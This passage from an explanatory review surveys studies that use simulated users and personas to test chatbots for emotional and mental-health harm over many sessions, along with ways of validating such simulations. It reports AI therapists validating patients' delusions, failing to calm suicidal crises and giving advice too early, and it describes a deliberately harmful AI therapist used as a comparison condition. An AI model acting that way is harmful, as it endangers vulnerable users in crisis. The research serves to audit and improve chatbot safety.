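4. After the session, a model writes a journal of the patient's next week, updates the scores again and decides whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt.
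5. The next session begins with the new scores and a record of earlier sessions.

Steenstra and colleagues created 15 patient personas and ran 369 simulated sessions to compare six conditions, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and a deliberately harmful AI therapist. They found that AI therapists sometimes validated patients' delusions and failed to calm suicidal crises. The harmful therapist lost every simulated patient after one session, so the simulation could at least distinguish very bad therapy from the rest.

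In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built life histories of 22 chatbot users, each of whom donated conversations covering at least six months. Software extracted facts about each person, arranged them into life stages and copied the person's writing style. The researchers varied tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 personas. In each of 14,256 simulations, a persona talked for 60 sessions to an assistant that kept dated notes so it could account for the time between sessions. In two-thirds of the simulations, a script introduced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through. In some of these, the persona later returned to the crisis, for example by asking for a next step or claiming to be fine while still showing distress.

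In crisis conversations, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulation. A test of single replies would miss this problem, because the same suggestion could be right a few weeks later. Only 1.8% of the scored sessions contained advice that clinicians considered unproductive, but sessions often lacked support that the clinicians expected. When the persona never returned to the crisis, this support was missing from 59% of the scored sessions on suicidal thoughts and 83% of those on anxiety.

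All the personas came from 22 users, so running many simulations doesn't make the sample of people any larger. The assistant's advice also didn't affect which course of recovery the script followed. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their results show how the assistant behaves, not whether it makes anyone better or worse.

Min and colleagues' method doesn't fully avoid the privacy problem. They warn that long conversation histories may identify people even after researchers remove names, and that personas may preserve recognisable parts of someone's life. *LifeSim* (2026) generates sequences of life events instead of using real conversation logs. That protects privacy, but researchers then have no real person's history to check the events against.

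### What simulated users can miss

Mitchell and colleagues object that simulated lives become unrealistic over long spans, because the number of directions a life could take keeps growing. If each session had a 98% chance of being a believable continuation of the last, only about 30% of 60-session simulations would stay believable throughout. Existing checks on realism hardly test this. In Min and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 87.9% of simulated messages and 88.0% of real ones faithful to the persona, but they rated messages individually. Steenstra and colleagues asked nine people with experience or knowledge of treating addiction to rate simulated patients. The patients scored 3.77 out of 5 for realism, but the sample came entirely from first sessions.

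Another objection is that personas may be stereotypes. A model told to play a lonely widower may repeat what other people write about lonely widowers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a way to check for this. Researchers compared answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities with answers from models told to adopt those identities, and tested whether the models sounded more like members of each group or like outsiders describing it.

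Mitchell and colleagues also argue that simulations can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data. If ChatGPT takes the place of small exchanges with relatives, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, a simulation could easily miss this, because a simulated user has no relatives unless the researchers or the model include them.

Researchers can also build the result into a simulation by accident. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated students who consulted chatbots over 15 and 50 days. After each exchange, a language model updated the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. Tamai and Dan identify which outcomes follow from their own rules, and they repeated the simulation with the updates reduced to 30% and 10% of their original size. Steenstra and colleagues' simulation has a similar weakness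 because it assumes a link between hopelessness and suicide. If a discouraging chatbot leads to more simulated suicides, the result partly reflects that assumption.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to one another and too positive in their feedback, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In a study of emotional harm, simulated users who rarely get frustrated could make a chatbot look safer than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users as unreliable proxies. Its sessions with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria lasted 35 to 40 minutes. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of simulated and real users over weeks or months.

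### What a simulation would have to predict

The evidence researchers need depends on what they claim a simulation can do. They could show that it is a good way to audit a chatbot by checking whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes, about as often, in real conversations. To show that the simulation predicts harm to people, they would have to compare its predictions with the results of a human trial.

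Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial would be a good first test of simulated users. A simulation would have to predict that warm chatbots would lose much of their advantage in engagement, while distress at separation rose and average emotional health stayed much the same. It should also predict how much people differ. The researchers would need to use a model trained before the results came out, because a later model might just reproduce them.

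Vaccaro and colleagues propose a numerical standard for proxy tasks that would also suit simulations. They suggest that a proxy should predict new results with an $R^2$ above 0.25, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

Here $y_i$ is each actual result, $\hat{y}_i$ is its prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the actual results. Suppose four chatbots raise loneliness by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points over six months, and a simulation predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The simulation ranks the chatbots in the right order, but its $R^2$ is only 0.2. A company could use it to choose the least harmful chatbot, but a regulator could not rely on it to decide whether that chatbot was safe.

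Passing this test for a four-week trial would not show that simulations can predict the results of a year-long one. Researchers would still need some long human trials to check simulations against, as they would for a surrogate index.

Even unvalidated simulations can make those trials safer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims to create 30 simulated users, and tests nine chatbots on them. The simulated users are not calibrated to real patients, so a good result wouldn't prove that a chatbot was safe for a year-long trial. But if a chatbot encourages a simulated user's delusions, researchers have good reason to fix it before giving it to a real person.
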